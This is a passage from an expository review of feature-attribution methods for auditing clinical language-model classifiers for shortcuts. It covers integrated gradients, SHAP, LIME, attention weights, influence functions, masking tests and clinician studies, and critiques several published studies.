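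Baselines also matter when tokens interact. Sarpong and Commey use the function *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, which could describe a model that responds to the word "diabetes" only under the heading "discharge diagnoses". If the input contains both and the baseline contains neither, integrated gradients gives each a score of ½. If the baseline contains the heading, "diabetes" scores 1 and the heading 0. An analyst who leaves headings in the baseline, treating them as a neutral part of the form, will therefore see every heading score 0, even if the model depends on it.

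Two respectable methods can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, whose values are 1 and 3 and whose baselines are both 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because that input limits the output. Shapley values split the credit equally, because raising either input alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

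The same formulas can score a model's internal features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a model's internal activations into many separate features. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) applies six attribution methods to these features and traces the scores back to the input.

### Attention weights

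Many language models contain an *attention* mechanism. As the model processes a token, attention assigns every token in the text a positive weight that determines how much information the model takes from it. The weights add up to 1. Because the model already calculates them, inspecting them requires no extra computation, and developers have often presented them as a record of which words mattered.

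Attention weights don't indicate whether a token raised or lowered the predicted risk. If a model gave the prefix a weight of 0.7 and the finding 0.3, a reader couldn't tell from those weights that the finding lowered the risk. A transformer also has many sets of weights, in several layers, and the user must pick one or average them. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a token can influence the output by routes that bypass attention, such as the memory of a recurrent network, an older design that reads text in sequence.

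Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions on a range of language tasks. The weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based scores. Jain and Wallace could also find very different weights that led to equivalent predictions. This might happen when two tokens carry the same information, because weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give the same average as weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

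Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They proposed four tests for recurrent networks, including a comparison with a model whose attention weights are all equal. They found that even when alternative weights reproduced the predictions, those weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. The existence of such alternatives therefore doesn't prove that the weights a model learned are uninformative.

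The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) doesn't expect this debate to end soon. An audit can avoid it by using methods designed to produce faithful importance scores for input tokens. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants such scores should prefer attention to those methods. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention doesn't really answer that question, since attention could be informative and still be a worse guide than integrated gradients. One compromise is to multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, which at least gives the score a sign.

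### Word pieces, long notes and missing words

Each feature in the two-feature model is a single number, but a language model converts each token into a list of hundreds of numbers, called an embedding. Gradient methods score each number in the list. Adding these scores gives one score per token and keeps the sign, which would be lost by taking their vector norm instead.

A tokenizer might split an identifier such as IC-20417 into "IC", "-", "204" and "17". With integrated gradients, an analyst can add the scores of the pieces to get a score for the whole identifier. Occlusion scores can't be added this way. If the model can detect the prefix from either "IC" or the hyphen, hiding one piece at a time will have little effect, so the analyst should hide all the pieces together.

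Scores for word fragments are hard to interpret. In their study of dementia transcripts, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde found "ing" and "tin" among the tokens with the highest average SHAP scores. "Dry" raised the predicted probability of dementia on average and "drying" lowered it, although both words describe the same picture. They removed punctuation and word endings of one or two characters before reporting their results. That is sensible in a study of patients' language, but in a search for artefacts it would remove the hyphen in IC- and the vertical bars between fields.

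In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2025), Miok, Klemen and colleagues trained a model on MIMIC-IV discharge summaries to predict whether patients with kidney stones had a long hospital stay. When they applied LIME to 20 summaries, the most frequent high-scoring tokens included underscores, numbers and words such as "no" and "Your". They treated these tokens as uninformative and showed that the list looks more medical without them. But underscores in MIMIC-IV replace identifying details such as names and dates. If patients who stay longer have more of these details in their notes, the underscores could predict the outcome, and removing them from the list would hide a real shortcut. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the model relies on the underscores or LIME scores them too highly.

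Attribution scores for long notes also depend on how developers shorten or divide the text. Miok and colleagues cut each summary off after 1,024 tokens, so the model never reads the rest and no method can score it. Other developers, such as Mu and Chen, divide notes into overlapping chunks, and the scores then depend on how the model combines them. If it averages the log-odds of four chunks, a token that adds 2 to the log-odds of its own chunk adds only 0.5 to those of the note. A header that appears in all four chunks may get four modest scores, which an analyst should add together. If the model uses only the highest-scoring chunk, tokens in the other three contribute nothing. A token in an overlap appears twice, so an analyst who tests its effect by hiding it has to hide both copies.

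Language models also insert tokens that aren't in the note. Many place a classification marker, usually abbreviated CLS, before the first word and base the prediction on the information gathered at that position. The marker itself contains nothing about the patient, but it can still receive a score. In their translation example, Sundararajan and colleagues kept the start and end markers in the baseline. With integrated gradients, a marker that is identical in the note and the baseline scores zero, so the words' scores add up to the whole difference between the model's outputs for the two. If analysts instead delete the markers' scores afterwards, the remaining scores probably won't add up to that difference.

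Finally, the analyst must choose between deleting a token and replacing it. Deletion can leave text unlike anything in the training data. Miok and colleagues wrote an artificial note about a woman with chest pain and used LIME to produce 500 versions with words missing. The model gave a long stay a probability above 0.75 for 86 of them, including some that were close to nonsense. They see this as a basic flaw of such methods, because the explanation then depends on how the model treats broken text. Their example is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the broken version they quote still mentions diabetes, chronic disease and nitroglycerin, which might reasonably suggest a long stay.

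Replacing the token with a mask symbol keeps the other tokens in position. Many language models learned to predict words hidden by this symbol during their general training, but may not have been trained on patient records that contain it. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding. No real word has this embedding, but they found it works well, and suggest this is because training tends to give unimportant words small values.

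A realistic substitute avoids strange inputs but changes what the score measures. Replacing IC- with another desk's prefix measures the difference between the two desks, which doubles the score to 5.889 in the two-feature model. The entry "Temperature: missing" is harder to replace. Deleting "missing" leaves the field empty, which the model may treat as another way to record a gap. Writing "37.0" instead removes the gap but adds a normal temperature that nobody measured.

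### Agreement between five methods on medical abstracts

With so many choices, different methods could easily pick out different words in the same text. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, measured how often this happens. Their model assigns medical abstracts to five categories by predicting whether the text implies each category's description. It was not trained on the abstracts.

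They compared SHAP, LIME, occlusion, gradient times input and attention times gradient. SHAP and LIME each used 1,000 altered copies per text. For each method, the researchers took the 20 tokens with the largest scores, positive or negative, and compared the lists with the Jaccard index:

agreement = tokens on both lists / tokens on either list

The average over all pairs of methods was 0.27. If each list holds 20 different tokens, a pair with that score shares eight or nine of them. This is far more than the two or so that random lists from a 200-token abstract would share, but more than half of each list is still missing from the other.

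| Category | Abstracts classified correctly | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| cancers | 85.7% | 0.33 |
| cardiovascular diseases | 84.2% | 0.28 |
| digestive diseases | 76.7% | 0.30 |
| nervous system diseases | 74.5% | 0.24 |
| general conditions | 6.0% | 0.17 |

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that methods agree more where the model performs better, and suggest using disagreement as a warning that a prediction is unreliable. Their data can't establish this relationship, because they measured agreement on only five abstracts, one per category, compared with 1,000 per category for accuracy. They also chose those five because the model classified them correctly and they contained clear medical terms.

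They also report that related methods agree more. SHAP and LIME averaged 0.31, and the two gradient methods 0.30, compared with 0.19 for SHAP and attention times gradient. But occlusion and gradient times input, which work quite differently, reached 0.29. Agreement between SHAP and LIME ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the abstract, so these averages could change with another five texts.

Some of the disagreement may arise because occlusion measured changes in probability, while gradient times input used the model's raw score before it was converted to a probability. As in the two-feature model, this makes evidence against a confident prediction look smaller under occlusion. If the model gives a category a probability of 99%, hiding a word that lowers that probability can raise it by at most one percentage point, so such words will rarely be in occlusion's top 20.

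Agreement among the methods doesn't guarantee that a word is medically relevant. All five methods selected "metastatic" in the cancer abstract and "liver" in the digestive one. In the nervous system abstract, which is about children recovering from speech surgery, the only word all five selected was "flap", a surgical term. In the general abstract, there was no word that all five selected.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also compared the direction of the scores. They took the ten words that integrated gradients associated most strongly with dementia and the ten it associated most strongly with the absence of dementia. SHAP gave the same direction for 11 of the 20, about as many as expected by chance. The integrated gradients scores were averages over five training runs of the model, while the SHAP scores came from only one of those runs, so differences between runs may explain part of the mismatch.

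## From token scores to a claim about the model

A token score applies to a single prediction. If IC- raises one patient's predicted risk, an auditor still has to find out how many other patients it affects and how often it makes the model wrong. That requires summarising the scores over many records, which can hide an artefact that is easy to see in single records.

### Totals, averages and rankings

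Suppose an analyst scores every token in 1,000 notes for a model that predicts stroke. The numbers are invented. Hemiparesis is weakness on one side of the body.

| Token | Notes with it | Copies per note | Score per copy | Total score | Notes where it is in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 1,000 | 40 | +0.02 | 800 | 0 |
| the heading STROKE SCALE | 200 | 1 | +1.5 | 300 | 200 |
| "hemiparesis" | 20 | 1 | +3.0 | 60 | 20 |

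The total score ranks "and" first, the average per copy ranks "hemiparesis" first, and the top-ten count ranks the heading first. The top-ten count suits a search for artefacts because headings and templates recur in many records, but it ignores the size of the scores, so a token that decides the prediction counts the same as one that barely makes the list. The count also depends on the attribution method. If the method hides all copies of a word together, "and" could score about 0.8 in every note and appear in many top-ten lists.

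Positive and negative scores can also cancel out when they are averaged across files. In the earlier model with a file prefix and a clinical finding, half of the files have the prefix associated with disease, which scores +2.944, and half have the other prefix, which scores −2.944. The average score for the prefix field is therefore 0, although the prefix decides every prediction. Averaging the absolute values gives 2.944 for the prefix and 1.386 for the finding, but loses the sign. Listing each prefix separately keeps it.

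The model's errors are worth examining. This model's prediction always follows the prefix, so it is wrong exactly when the prefix points to the wrong answer. In every error, the prefix contributes 2.944 towards the wrong answer. The finding points to the right answer in 80% of the errors, so on average it contributes 0.832 against the mistake. Across all records, however, both features usually support the prediction, and the finding appears to usefully complement the prefix.

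A summary of the whole dataset can also dilute a shortcut that affects few records. A heading that appears in 2% of notes and scores +3 there adds only 0.06 to an average over all notes. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), which reviews methods for finding shortcuts in medical images, describes two alternatives to averaging, searching for samples with unusual explanations and searching for unusual concepts inside the model. Experts then judge whether the results are medically relevant. An analyst of clinical notes could similarly group the notes by their highest-scoring tokens and read a few from each group.

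### Influential training examples

Token scores show what the model responded to in a record, but not which training records led it to respond that way. *Instance attribution* methods try to identify those training records. A common one, the influence function, estimates how a prediction would change if a particular example had slightly more weight in training. The auditor then has to read the most influential examples, which may be long, and work out what they have in common.

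Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, proposed scoring the tokens inside the influential training examples, which they call *training-feature attribution*. In one version, the score is a gradient:

score of token *j* in training example *i* = ∂(influence of example *i* on the prediction) / ∂(token *j*)

One way to summarise the results for a prediction is to take the most and least influential training examples, pick the highest-scoring token from each, and rank these tokens by how often they occur. Another is to train a simple word-count classifier to separate the most influential examples from the least, and report the words with the largest weights. Influence functions take a lot of computation, so the method uses approximations, including one that looks for training examples whose internal representation resembles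 that of the test example.

They first tried to recover a known artefact. Some film reviews contain a numerical rating such as 8/10, which a model can use instead of judging the text. Reversing the rating changed their model's prediction for 34% of the test reviews. The table gives the percentage of test reviews in which a rating was among the top five tokens.

| How the tokens were scored | Test review only | Similar training reviews | Influential training reviews |
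|---|---|---|---|
| gradients | 64% | 84% | 98% |
| integrated gradients | 78% | 53% | 78% |
| word-count classifier | – | 99% | 48% |

Some combinations were excellent, but adding training reviews to integrated gradients did not improve the results and in one case made them much worse. An auditor who didn't know the artefact in advance could not tell which combination to trust. The test also favoured the methods, because every test review contained a rating.

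Training examples help more clearly when the artefact is a pattern rather than a word. Models that predict whether one sentence implies another often predict that it does when the two share many words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used test pairs in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. Token scores on such a pair can't expose the pattern, because any word they highlight in the second sentence is a shared word. In the training pairs, only some words are shared, and the top-scoring training token was a shared word in 38% to 81% of cases, depending on the method, compared with 17% for a random token.

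The researchers then looked for artefacts that nobody had listed, in tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. They collected the top tokens from misclassified tweets and excluded words found in a dictionary of hate speech, since a model is supposed to use those. Token scores alone yielded the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&". Training-feature attribution yielded "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Reading the influential tweets without token scores had revealed nothing.

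Replacing each candidate token with a mask symbol changed the prediction in 33.3% of cases for "white", 12.7% for "the", 7.6% for "!" and 5.0% for "trash", compared with 1.8% for a random token. The model did depend on these tokens, but whether all of them are artefacts is debatable. The punctuation marks are more convincing examples than "white" and "trash", which together form an insult and so may be legitimate evidence for the prediction.

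Their last case involved yes-or-no questions about a passage. The most influential training examples tended to have the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?". When the researchers changed "the same as" to "different from", every answer should have reversed, but only 23% did. This form of question wasn't tied to either answer in the training data, so it doesn't meet their definition of an artefact. The model's failure to reverse its answers is still a serious fault, and a list of top tokens from the test questions probably wouldn't have revealed it.

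They also asked nine graduate students in machine learning to find artefacts that the researchers had planted in film reviews, such as particular adjectives or first names. The students saw ten misclassified reviews per task and could test their own inputs on the model. They identified 3.7% of the artefacts when shown influential training reviews, 31.6% when shown token scores and 47.0% when shown both. With so few participants, the difference between 31.6% and 47.0% is uncertain. Even with both, the students missed more than half of the artefacts, although they were specialists and knew that there were artefacts to find.

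Pezeshkpour and colleagues think the biggest weakness of their approach is that it needs a good validation set. An auditor needs records in which the artefact misleads the model, and these are scarce at the hospital that supplied the training data. Of 500 records from that hospital, the model with the file prefix would misclassify about 25, compared with about 250 of 500 at a hospital where the prefix is uninformative.

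### A filter that makes the chart look clinical

The researchers in the tweet study removed legitimate words to make artefacts stand out. Miok and colleagues did the opposite, removing underscores, numbers and function words from LIME's explanations of hospital stays among kidney stone patients. Their original chart showed the most frequent of 200 tokens, which came from the top ten in each of 20 summaries. The filtered chart featured "pain", "blood", "ureteral" and "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder with a camera).

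A doctor who saw only the filtered chart would probably conclude that the model had learned some urology, but the model still receives the underscores. Miok and colleagues argue that such tokens often score highly because of their frequency or position in the document rather than their meaning. That is a reason to suspect a shortcut, since frequency and position are what a model would learn from a template. Miok and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can remove expressions that become meaningful in context. "No" is an example, because "no fever" and "fever" call for different predictions.

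The filter also lets late information through. Staff write a discharge summary when the stay is over, so "cystoscopy" may refer to a procedure the patient had during it. Because a longer stay leaves time for more procedures, the word would then leak information about the length of stay, but it would look like a legitimate predictor in the filtered chart.

Another experiment by Miok and colleagues shows that even the unfiltered chart is hard to interpret. They deleted the ten highest-scoring tokens from each summary one at a time, starting with the highest. The model's confidence typically fell sharply after the first one or two deletions and changed little after the third or fourth. Deleting random tokens had a weaker and more gradual effect, so LIME's highest scores did identify tokens that affected the model's confidence.

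The chart, however, counts a summary's tenth token as much as its first. If only the top four had a noticeable effect, 120 of the 200 tokens in the chart contributed very little. If the underscores are all among those 120, they are harmless, but if they are at the top of many lists, the model may depend on them. A chart of the top two tokens per summary would have helped to distinguish these cases. An auditor can filter the list to make the medical terms easier to read, but should publish the unfiltered list beside the filtered one.

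### Counting the clinically recognised tokens

Instead of filtering the list, an analyst can calculate how much of it makes medical sense. Huang and colleagues do this in X-FEMR for CLMBR-T-Base, a foundation model with 141 million parameters trained on 2.57 million patient records from Stanford. They used it to predict whether a patient would stay in hospital for at least seven days and whether a patient would be moved to intensive care. For each task, they compiled a list of codes that earlier research supports, including the vital signs in a standard early-warning score. They then calculated

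share = occurrences of recognised tokens / occurrences of all tokens in the SHAP analysis

The share was 31% (2,257 of 7,296) for length of stay and 27% (1,985 of 7,305) for intensive care. Heart rate was the most frequent code in both tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that the explanations align well with clinical knowledge.

The formula counts how often tokens occur and ignores the size of their SHAP scores. Nurses record vital signs often, so these codes make up a large part of many hospital records. If they made up 30% of all events, choosing events at random would also give about 30%. Huang and colleagues don't report that baseline. They also don't examine whether the remaining 70% consists of artefacts or of useful information missing from their lists.

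A recognised token can itself be part of a shortcut. Agniel and colleagues found that the timing of a blood test often predicted survival better than its result. Heart rate measurements could work the same way if staff take them more often when they are worried about a patient. The model might then respond to the number of measurements rather than the heart rate itself, and the formula would still count these tokens as clinically sound.

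A bigger problem is that the SHAP scores come from the smaller model, or *surrogate*, that Huang and colleagues trained to imitate CLMBR-T-Base's yes-or-no predictions, not from CLMBR-T-Base itself. They acknowledge a mismatch between the two models, and the published scores allow a rough estimate of its size. On intensive care, the surrogate had a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.25 and an accuracy of 99.38%. These numbers fit a test set of 487 patients with four positive cases, of which the surrogate found one.

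About 4.4% of the patients actually went to intensive care, which would be about 21 in a test set of that size, but CLMBR-T-Base predicted a transfer for only about 1%. The four positive cases were therefore almost certainly its predictions rather than actual transfers, and the surrogate missed three of them. For length of stay, the same arithmetic suggests that the surrogate reproduced 55 of CLMBR-T-Base's 91 positive predictions and added 79 that CLMBR-T-Base didn't make. The surrogate could easily lack a shortcut that CLMBR-T-Base uses, and it could also have learned shortcuts that CLMBR-T-Base doesn't use.

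A surrogate can give misleading attributions even if it matches every answer of the original model. For example, a surrogate trained on the two-feature model's yes-or-no answers could match all of them by using the prefix alone. SHAP applied to this surrogate would give the finding a score of zero, even though the finding affects the original model's confidence.

### Three explanations of one Alzheimer's classifier

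Mamalakis and colleagues report a case in which one explanation of a classifier seems to show artefacts and another doesn't. They took baseline records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research cohort, removed administrative columns such as the site identifier, and wrote each row out as text, so that "sex: 0" became "The patient's sex is: male". The records cover 1,143 controls and 1,648 people with mild cognitive impairment. The researchers call the second group "Alzheimer's" for convenience, although mild cognitive impairment is milder and does not always lead to dementia.

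Their classifier, a version of the language model ModernBERT, correctly sorted 72% of the test records into the two groups. To explain the classifier, they trained another network, an "explanation optimizer", to merge the results of six attribution methods into one set of scores. One version of the optimizer used the classifier's ordinary activations, another used the features of a sparse autoencoder, and a third used those features with a constraint on how the scores vary across patients.

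Mamalakis and colleagues report that the version without the autoencoder focused on task artefacts, such as "instruction counts" and label-like patterns, while the other two highlighted meaningful clinical signs. They conclude that the autoencoder makes explanations more reliable. But all three versions explain the same classifier, so the more clinical explanations are better only if that classifier doesn't rely on artefacts. If it does, the version without the autoencoder correctly showed a fault that the other two left out.

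There is also reason to doubt that the version without the autoencoder found artefacts at all. The judgement came from the language model GPT-5.1, and the paper reproduces its answers for the ADNI records:

| Explanation | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| without autoencoder | task names, specific scores, intrusion counts, slow results on a timed test | hardly anything |
| with autoencoder | score terms including "Intrusions", demographics, wording about errors | demographics, test headers and structural elements, mainly in the most impaired group |
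| with autoencoder and constraint | whole blocks of cognitive tests, demographics | demographics, vital signs and test labels |

The paper's most specific example of an artefact, "instruction counts", is probably a slip for "intrusion counts", a standard measure of memory. An intrusion is a word that a patient wrongly recalls as part of a memorised list, and ADNI's word-learning test counts these errors in every round. The answers mention "intrusion counts", and none of the fields the paper lists counts instructions. The explanation with the autoencoder also highlighted intrusions.

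The task names are better candidates for artefacts, but the contrast between the versions does not hold here. In the three-group task, which separates early from late impairment, the explanation with the autoencoder highlighted headers and structural elements, while the one without it highlighted almost nothing.

Headers also need a different interpretation in these records than in ordinary notes. Because a program wrote the text, nearly every record should contain the same headers, and a phrase that is in every record can't help a classifier tell patients apart. A high score on a header could reflect the value next to it, since transformers pass information between neighbouring words and Mamalakis and colleagues calculated their scores at the last of 22 layers, after much mixing. But if the program left out fields with missing values, the presence of a header could show that somebody had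 completed the test, because the researchers kept fields that were up to 20% empty.

GPT-5.1's answers are weak evidence. It received one file per diagnostic group, containing the full text of each record alongside the highlighted parts, and had to identify which file contained the impaired patients. In the two-group task it was right under all three explanations, but it could have inferred the answer from the patients' test results without using the highlights. In the three-group task it may have relied on the amount of highlighting, since it assigned the most severe disease to the file with the most highlighted text.

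The question was also the wrong one for judging an explanation of a classifier. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) proposes a better test for medical images, in which a second model follows the explanation to score parts of an image and researchers compare its scores with the classifier's output. For a similar test in the ADNI study, GPT-5.1 would have had to predict the classifier's answers from the highlights alone, including the 28% that were wrong. The ADNI researchers could also have masked the task names and run the classifier again, but they masked no tokens in this part of the study.

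Mamalakis and colleagues place more weight on stability, meaning that small changes in a record should change its explanation only slightly. The versions with the autoencoder did well on this. Stability is desirable, but an explanation that gave every record the same scores would be perfectly stable no matter what the classifier did. Stability also didn't lead to agreement about which tests mattered. For the impaired group, a reading test contributed 0.00 according to one version of the optimizer and 0.50 according to the version with the constraint, where it was the highest of all nine groups of fields. They suggest using such results to decide which assessments to prioritise, but a clinic would drop the reading test if it used the first version and rank it first if it used the second.

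The second dataset, BrainLat, which covers several Latin American countries, contains a more plausible artefact. The researchers filled gaps in fields such as age and years of education with values based on the patient's diagnosis group. As with the invented potassium averages, these repeated values can reveal the diagnosis. The classifier trained on ADNI could not have learned this pattern, and its accuracy on BrainLat was only about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. After full training on BrainLat, accuracy rose to 84%, and some of that gain may come from the filled-in values.

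The low accuracy on BrainLat doesn't prove that the classifier had learned a shortcut from ADNI, because BrainLat uses different cognitive tests and includes another type of dementia. On the available evidence, the explanations and the way GPT-5.1 judged them are more clearly at fault than the classifier.

### Clinicians and explanations of biased models

People often justify model explanations by saying doctors will notice when the model's reasoning is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants reviewed descriptions, chest X-rays and laboratory results for patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary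 disease.

Each participant judged two cases alone and then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
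| biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by far more than the standard models raised it. Heatmaps reduced that loss by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They could have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point reduction would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an obviously biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age, and its heatmaps highlighted bones instead of lungs. To notice the fault, a clinician had to realise that the highlighted area was irrelevant to pneumonia and then distrust the prediction. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

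The crowd workers who improved the newsgroup classifier with LIME had an easier job than the clinicians, because Ribeiro and colleagues asked them to judge the classifier itself. The clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient, and each saw only three predictions from biased models. A heatmap also shows which part of an image influenced the prediction, but not which feature of that part mattered. A high score on the words "Age: 84" would be more explicit, though it might not seem suspicious either, since older people do get pneumonia more often.

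Later studies have mostly tested whether explanations improve decisions in general. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but that further increase was not statistically significant.

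*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports a similar result for clinicians who estimated the age of a pregnancy. The model's predictions reduced their errors, but explanations didn't significantly change how much they relied on the model or said they trusted it. Those who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some estimates and less about others, which may mean they were using the explanations to decide when to trust the model.

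*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues that explanations can help doctors tell correct predictions from incorrect ones even if they don't reproduce the model's reasoning. It cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI's predictions came with heatmaps. But it concedes that explanations can't reliably reveal when a model depends on a spurious correlation. A radiologist can reject a wrong prediction about one patient without discovering why the model made it, leaving the shortcut to affect the next patient.

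The effect of an explanation also depends on its form and the reader's experience. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Prinster and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate, and more receptive to the AI's advice, when explanations pointed to features of the image than when they showed typical examples. Gaube and colleagues found that explanations mainly helped less experienced clinicians. Greater receptivity helps only when the advice is good, and it could increase the harm from a biased model.

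*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, identified 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Three of those still reported problems such as over-reliance on the AI, particularly when clinicians were short of time or found the explanations very reassuring. A chart of top tokens that shows "pain" and "blood" but omits the underscores is likely to be similarly reassuring.

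## Tests that show whether a prediction depends on a token

A high attribution score on a suspicious token is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on the token. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 proof that methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP can do no better than random guessing at identifying spurious features. Researchers therefore test for reliance directly, by changing the token, the training data or the hospital and measuring how the predictions change.

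The table shows the results six such tests would give for the earlier two-feature model, where a file prefix agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of records and a clinical finding agrees in 80%.

| Test | Predictions that change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no change | – | 95% |
| mask the prefix | 23% | 80% |
| swap it for the other prefix | 100% | 5% |
| shuffle the prefixes across patients | 50% | 50% |
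| train a new model on the prefix alone | – | 95% |
| train a new model without the prefix | – | 80% |
| use the original model where the prefix is uninformative | – | 50% |

The prefix determines every prediction of this model, but only the swap makes that obvious. Masking the prefix leaves 77% of the predictions unchanged, because in those records the finding supports the same prediction and determines it when the prefix is gone.

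### Masking a token

A masking test applies occlusion to a whole test set. An auditor hides the token in every record that contains it and counts the predictions that change. Almost any edit will change a few predictions, so the auditor also masks random tokens of similar frequency as a baseline. A count well above the baseline shows that the model's predictions depend on the token. That dependence isn't necessarily a mistake, because masking a relevant symptom such as "fever" would change predictions too.

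A duplicate elsewhere in the record can hide the model's reliance on the token, as it can with occlusion scores. The test overstates that reliance if the model reacts to the gap or the mask symbol.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, removed all mentions of alcohol and smoking from social history notes and asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about the patient's drug use. The removal changed 31.7% of its answers. This is strong evidence that the mentions matter, but without a comparison that removes other phrases of similar length, it's hard to say how much of the change came from losing those mentions in particular and how much from damage to the text.

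### Deletion and insertion tests on dementia transcripts

Deletion and insertion tests mask many tokens at once to check whether the tokens that an attribution method ranks highest support the prediction. In August 2026, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde used both tests on three dementia classifiers built from the language model BERT. The first takes only the transcript as input. The second takes the transcript inside a sentence template that ends with a blank for the diagnosis, but does not use the blank to classify. The third, called DAPF, uses the same template and predicts the word that fills the blank.

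Each classifier was trained five times, from different random starting points, on 213 transcripts from two collections and tested on 48 descriptions of the cookie-theft picture. Integrated gradients then ranked the tokens in each test transcript by how much they raised the predicted probability of dementia, *P*.

deletion score = *P*(full transcript) − *P*(transcript with the top tokens masked)

insertion score = *P*(top tokens restored) − *P*(masked transcript at the start)

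Both scores should be positive if the top tokens support a prediction of dementia. The insertion test presumably began with more than the top tokens masked, as is usual. Otherwise, unmasking those tokens would restore the full transcript and the two scores would be equal, but the published scores differ. The table gives the average scores in percentage points, with the standard deviation across the five training runs.

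| Classifier | Deletion, top 20% | Deletion, top 50% | Insertion, top 20% | Insertion, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transcript alone | 1.4 ± 3.3 | 0.7 ± 2.8 | 8.1 ± 3.9 | 12.2 ± 5.6 |
| transcript in template | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 2.6 ± 4.4 | 7.9 ± 2.9 | 12.3 ± 4.2 |
| DAPF | 0.6 ± 1.3 | −3.2 ± 1.4 | −3.5 ± 4.0 | −9.2 ± 6.1 |

DAPF was the most accurate of the three, at 82.9% compared with 80.8% for each of the others, although with 48 transcripts that is a difference of one transcript. Yet restoring the words that supposedly pointed to dementia made DAPF less likely to predict it. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde conclude that a classifier can contain much information about the diagnosis even when its token scores are a poor guide to its predictions. The insertion scores support this conclusion better than the deletion scores, most of which are smaller than the variation between runs.

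Scores for individual words were also unstable across the repeated runs. "Cookies" had an average attribution of +0.11 towards dementia in DAPF, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so it probably counted against dementia in some runs. An auditor who had trained the model only once could have concluded that the word counted either towards dementia or against it.

These tests evaluate a whole ranking rather than a particular token. DAPF seemed to treat the token "xx", which is probably left over from the transcribers' mark for unintelligible speech, as evidence against dementia. The study masked "xx" only together with other high-ranking tokens. To find out whether "xx" itself affects the predictions, a researcher would have to mask it alone in the 11 test transcripts that contain it.

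### Records unlike anything the model has seen

A transcript with half its words masked doesn't resemble anything in the training data, and Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn that their results at 50% masking may partly reflect this. In another version of the test, they ranked tokens by the absolute value of their scores. Masking the top half raised the predicted probability of dementia by 18 to 39 percentage points, depending on the classifier. They infer that many of the largest scores belonged to words that counted against dementia. However, a description with half its words missing might look like the speech of someone with dementia no matter which words are missing. Masking random words would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but they report no such comparison.

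According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), masking is a valid test only if the model saw masked text during training. Otherwise, the gaps can push predictions towards one class, an effect known as *missingness bias*. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a brain scan that a model correctly classified as showing a tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the model's answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the effect over a whole dataset:

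missingness bias = sum over classes of *m* × ln(*m* / *c*)

Here *c* is the share of intact records that the model puts in a class, and *m* is the share of masked records that it puts in the same class. If a two-class model calls 50% of intact records positive but 78% of masked ones, its bias is about 0.17.

One remedy is to retrain the model on partly masked records. In Sridhar and colleagues' experiments, this reduced the bias to about 0.006 on three medical tables, but left 0.17 and 0.15 on two sets of medical exam questions. Using a model's built-in support for missing values sometimes made the bias worse. They also propose applying a small linear correction to the model's outputs, which takes less computation than retraining and often worked as well or better. Because they fit this correction to make predictions on masked records match those on intact ones, it might also remove part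 of a real effect. An auditor who uses it would do well to publish the uncorrected result too.

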